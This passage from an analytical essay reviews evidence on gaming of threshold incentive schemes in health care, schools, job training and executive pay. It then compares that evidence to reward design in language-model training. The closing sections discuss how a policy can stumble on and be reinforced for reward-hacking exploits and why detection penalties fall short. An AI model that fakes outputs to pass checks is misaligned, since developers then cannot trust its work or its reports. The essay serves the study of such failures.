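The sliding scale reduces the jump at the threshold from $4 million to about $1.05 million. It also pays $40,000 for each point an ACO gains below the threshold, so an ACO far below it has a reason to improve. Neither rule pays anything for improvement above the threshold.

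The drawback of the sliding scale is that savings can again make up for poor quality. An ACO with a quality score of 45 and savings of $23 million receives $4.14 million, more than an ACO with a score of 90 and savings of $10 million.

### Did quality hold?

*Association of Pathways to Success Launch With Quality in Beneficiaries With Traditional Medicare* (Ying, Shay and colleagues, 2025) examines a reform that strengthened ACOs' financial incentives. Before 2019, most ACOs could share in savings without risking losses. The reform, which took effect in July 2019, required them to move towards sharing losses too. The study compared how care changed for patients in 514 ACOs and for patients whose doctors did not participate, using two measures that counted towards ACOs' quality scores and two that did not.

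| Measure | Counted? | Change relative to other patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure admissions, per 1,000 patients a quarter | Yes | +3.5 | −4.8 to 11.9 |
| Emergency visits for heart failure without admission, per 1,000 patients a quarter | No | +6.5 | −3.7 to 16.6 |
| Readmissions within 30 days | Yes | +0.61 points | 0.23 to 0.98 |
| Observation stays within 30 days | No | −0.16 points | −0.33 to 0.02 |

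Readmissions rose by about 4 percent of the original rate, even though they counted towards the score. A floor on a composite score allows a loss that small on one measure. The intervals for heart failure are too wide to rule out a moderate decline in care.

The last row tests for a known way of faking the readmission rate, which is to keep a returning patient under observation without formally readmitting them. Ying and colleagues expected observation stays to increase but found no increase.

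The study ended in March 2020, before the all-or-nothing rule, so it cannot show whether that rule distorted behaviour. The rule's two years are hard to study because they fell during the pandemic. The regulation also raises the score of an ACO affected by an emergency to the threshold, which may have protected some ACOs from the all-or-nothing rule. The threshold then depended on scores from the same year, so an ACO could not know exactly what score it needed. Clustering just above the threshold should be easier to detect from 2024 onwards.

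For *Accountable Care Organization Leader Perspectives on the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, Khullar, Schpero and colleagues (2024) interviewed leaders of 49 ACOs in late 2022, when the all-or-nothing rule still applied. The leaders described three main priorities: annual wellness visits, better care after patients leave hospital, and fuller recording of patients' illnesses. One leader called the recording of illnesses "an arms race across the industry". Recording more illness can raise an ACO's spending benchmark, which makes its savings look larger even if its spending stays the same.

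A quality floor does not prevent this, because the inflated measure is savings. *Accountable Care Organization Efficiency on Entry and Shared Savings Bonuses* describes the benchmark as the main determinant of financial success in the program, so the incentive is strong. Khullar and colleagues also cite research that found modest improvements in quality and spending. The program may therefore have improved care overall, but how much its quality floor contributed is unknown.

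### Pupils near the pass mark

Other schemes give clearer evidence about thresholds. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 US law, schools were judged largely by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. If the pass mark is 60, a school improves its pass rate by raising a pupil from 58 to 60, but not by raising another from 20 to 50.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, compared Chicago pupils who took tests after the No Child Left Behind Act came into force with pupils who had similar earlier scores but took the tests before it. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest pupils. They found the same pattern after a similar local reform in 1996.

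Other changes in the schools could explain a difference between two groups of pupils, but are less likely to explain the same pattern in both reforms. The standards also varied by grade and year, and teachers appear to have shifted their attention towards pupils near whichever standard applied.

### Targets in English health care

Threshold schemes can also lead people to change the records. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) reviewed official data and inspection reports on targets for the English health service. Managers of hospitals and ambulance services that missed key targets risked public criticism and losing their jobs.

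One target required ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Performance improved sharply, but some services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. Services could also decide which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share that did ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

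Another target limited time in emergency departments to four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to about 5 percent in 2004. Bevan and Hood describe reports of hospitals that brought in extra staff while inspectors were measuring performance, and of patients who waited in ambulances outside because the clock started only when they entered. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. They recommended making the details of measurement less predictable, an approach similar to Zhang and colleagues' use of hidden tests on GPU kernels.

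A later study suggests that much of the benefit was real. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2021), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that many patients left emergency departments just before the four-hour limit. They used the pattern of waits away from the limit to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. The target shortened waits for affected patients by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14 percent. Doctors also admitted more patients to hospital, probably some of them only to meet the deadline.

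These estimates depend on an assumption about how waits would have been distributed without the target. Still, they show that clustering at a threshold is poor evidence of harm by itself, because the cluster can come from doctors rushing to see patients before the deadline or from clerks altering the records.

### Moving results across a deadline

People can sometimes meet a threshold by choosing when to report a result. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) studied US job-training agencies that earned annual awards for meeting standards such as a minimum employment rate. An agency counted a trainee's result when it formally ended the person's enrolment, which it could do up to 90 days after training finished.

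Suppose the standard is 60 percent and 58 of 100 trainees have jobs. An agency that delays reporting on five of the unemployed trainees reports 58 out of 95, or 61 percent, without finding anyone else a job. If the agency has no chance of meeting the standard this year, it has an incentive to report all its unemployed trainees now and start the next year with a better group.

Courty and Marschke found that agencies timed their reports in ways that increased their awards. They also found evidence that this manipulation made the training less effective.

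Executives can similarly raise their bonuses by moving profit between years. In *CEO Bonus Plans*, Murphy and Jensen (2011) describe a common plan in which the bonus is zero below a minimum level of performance, increases with performance above it, and stops increasing at a cap. For example, suppose a bonus is zero below $80 million in annual profit, starts at $0.5 million at $80 million, and rises evenly to $1.5 million at $120 million. If a company earns $60 million one year and $100 million the next, it pays bonuses of $0 and $1 million. If the chief executive moves $20 million of profit into the second year, total profit is unchanged, but the bonuses become $0 and $1.5 million.

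Murphy and Jensen recommend a straight-line bonus without jumps or bends, so that moving profit between years has no effect on total pay. This is sound advice for a single measure that people can shift over time. It does not help with a trade-off between two measures, where a weighted sum can lead people to put all their effort into one.

The evidence that executives shift profits is stronger at the bonus cap than at the minimum. *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1985) reported that managers made accounting choices that lowered profits both when they had missed the minimum and when they had passed the cap. *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings* (Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan, 1995) confirmed the result at the cap but found no such behaviour below the minimum, and concluded that Healy's method had probably produced his result there.

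### Care that earned nothing

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework, a pay scheme for family doctors, began in 2004 with 146 indicators and provided about a quarter of their income. For most clinical indicators, a practice earned no points until it had treated a minimum share of eligible patients, then earned more as the share rose, up to a cap. The scheme added the points together, so a practice could miss the floor on one indicator and still earn points for the rest.

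*Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-Incentivised Clinical Activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) tracked 23 activities that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it did not, across 148 English practices with about 650,000 patients. It compared the results with projections of the trends from before the scheme.

In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities improved faster than before. Progress then levelled off, but 14 of these activities were still above their projected levels in the third year. The unrewarded activities showed no overall change in the first year, but by the third they were significantly below their projected levels. Doran and colleagues describe this harm as small.

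Care was already improving before 2004, so unrewarded activities could continue to improve and still end up below the projected trend. Nearly every practice joined the scheme at the same time, which left no good comparison group to show whether improvement would have slowed anyway. However, the gap between rewarded and unrewarded care is what the multitask model predicts, and a study of only the first year would have missed it.

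Publishing quality measures can have a similar effect to paying for them. In 2002, the US government began publishing selected quality measures for nursing homes nationwide. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that homes improved on the published measures and got worse on unpublished ones. The homes supplied the data for the published measures themselves, so some of the improvement may have been in reporting rather than care, but that would not explain the decline on the unpublished measures.

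### How far the comparison with training goes

Some of these findings depend only on how a scheme converts measures into payment, so they should apply equally to a reward function. Medicare pays the same for scores of 74 and 90, just as a gate gives no reward for exceeding its floor. A false ambulance time earns as much credit as a true one with the same value. Adding indicators to the family doctors' scheme could protect only the care those indicators covered.

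The Chicago result has a close parallel in GRPO, although in GRPO no one decides where to direct the effort. GRPO needs groups that contain both passes and failures. A group of eight contains both 99 percent of the time if the policy has an even chance of passing, but only 8 percent of the time if the chance is 1 percent or 99 percent. Training therefore concentrates on borderline problems, as the teachers seem to have concentrated on borderline pupils. The consequences may be less serious, since a model can apply what it learns on those problems to harder ones.

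The comparison is weaker where the results depend on human motives. Family doctors largely kept providing unrewarded care, presumably because they thought their patients needed it. A model has only its habits from earlier training, and long training on a different reward can weaken them. Evidence from professionals may therefore understate how far an unrewarded quality can fall in a trained model.

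The risk of detection also affects employees and models in training differently. Suppose 5 percent of fakes are detected. An employee who would gain a £1,000 bonus by cheating but lose a job worth £50,000 to them if caught would lose £1,550 on average. In training, a detected fake often earns zero, the same as an honest failure, so faking cannot lower the expected reward of a model that is unable to succeed honestly. To remove the expected gain, the developer would need a penalty at least 19 times as large as the reward, and it would also apply to any honest output that the detector wrongly flagged.

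Workers dislike effort, so they may neglect an unmeasured task once the measured one has tired them. A model does not tire, so adding a reward term may harm its other qualities less than a bonus harms a worker's other tasks.

The number of attempts probably matters most for faking. Suppose an exploit appears by accident in one of every 100,000 outputs. A typist who completes 50 questionnaires a day would need about eight working years to produce that many. The mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues generated 80,000 responses in each pass through its problems, enough for a 55 percent chance that the exploit would appear at least once. If the other responses in the group failed, GRPO would reinforce the exploit, as it did with the copied PyTorch code. People need fewer accidents because they can find exploits by planning and tell one another about them, but a policy can learn an exploit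 that nobody involved has thought of.

Unlike the managers of a public scheme, developers can stop a training run, discard the damaged policy, fix the check and restart from an earlier copy. Medicare can change its rule for the following year, but it cannot repeat the care patients have already received.
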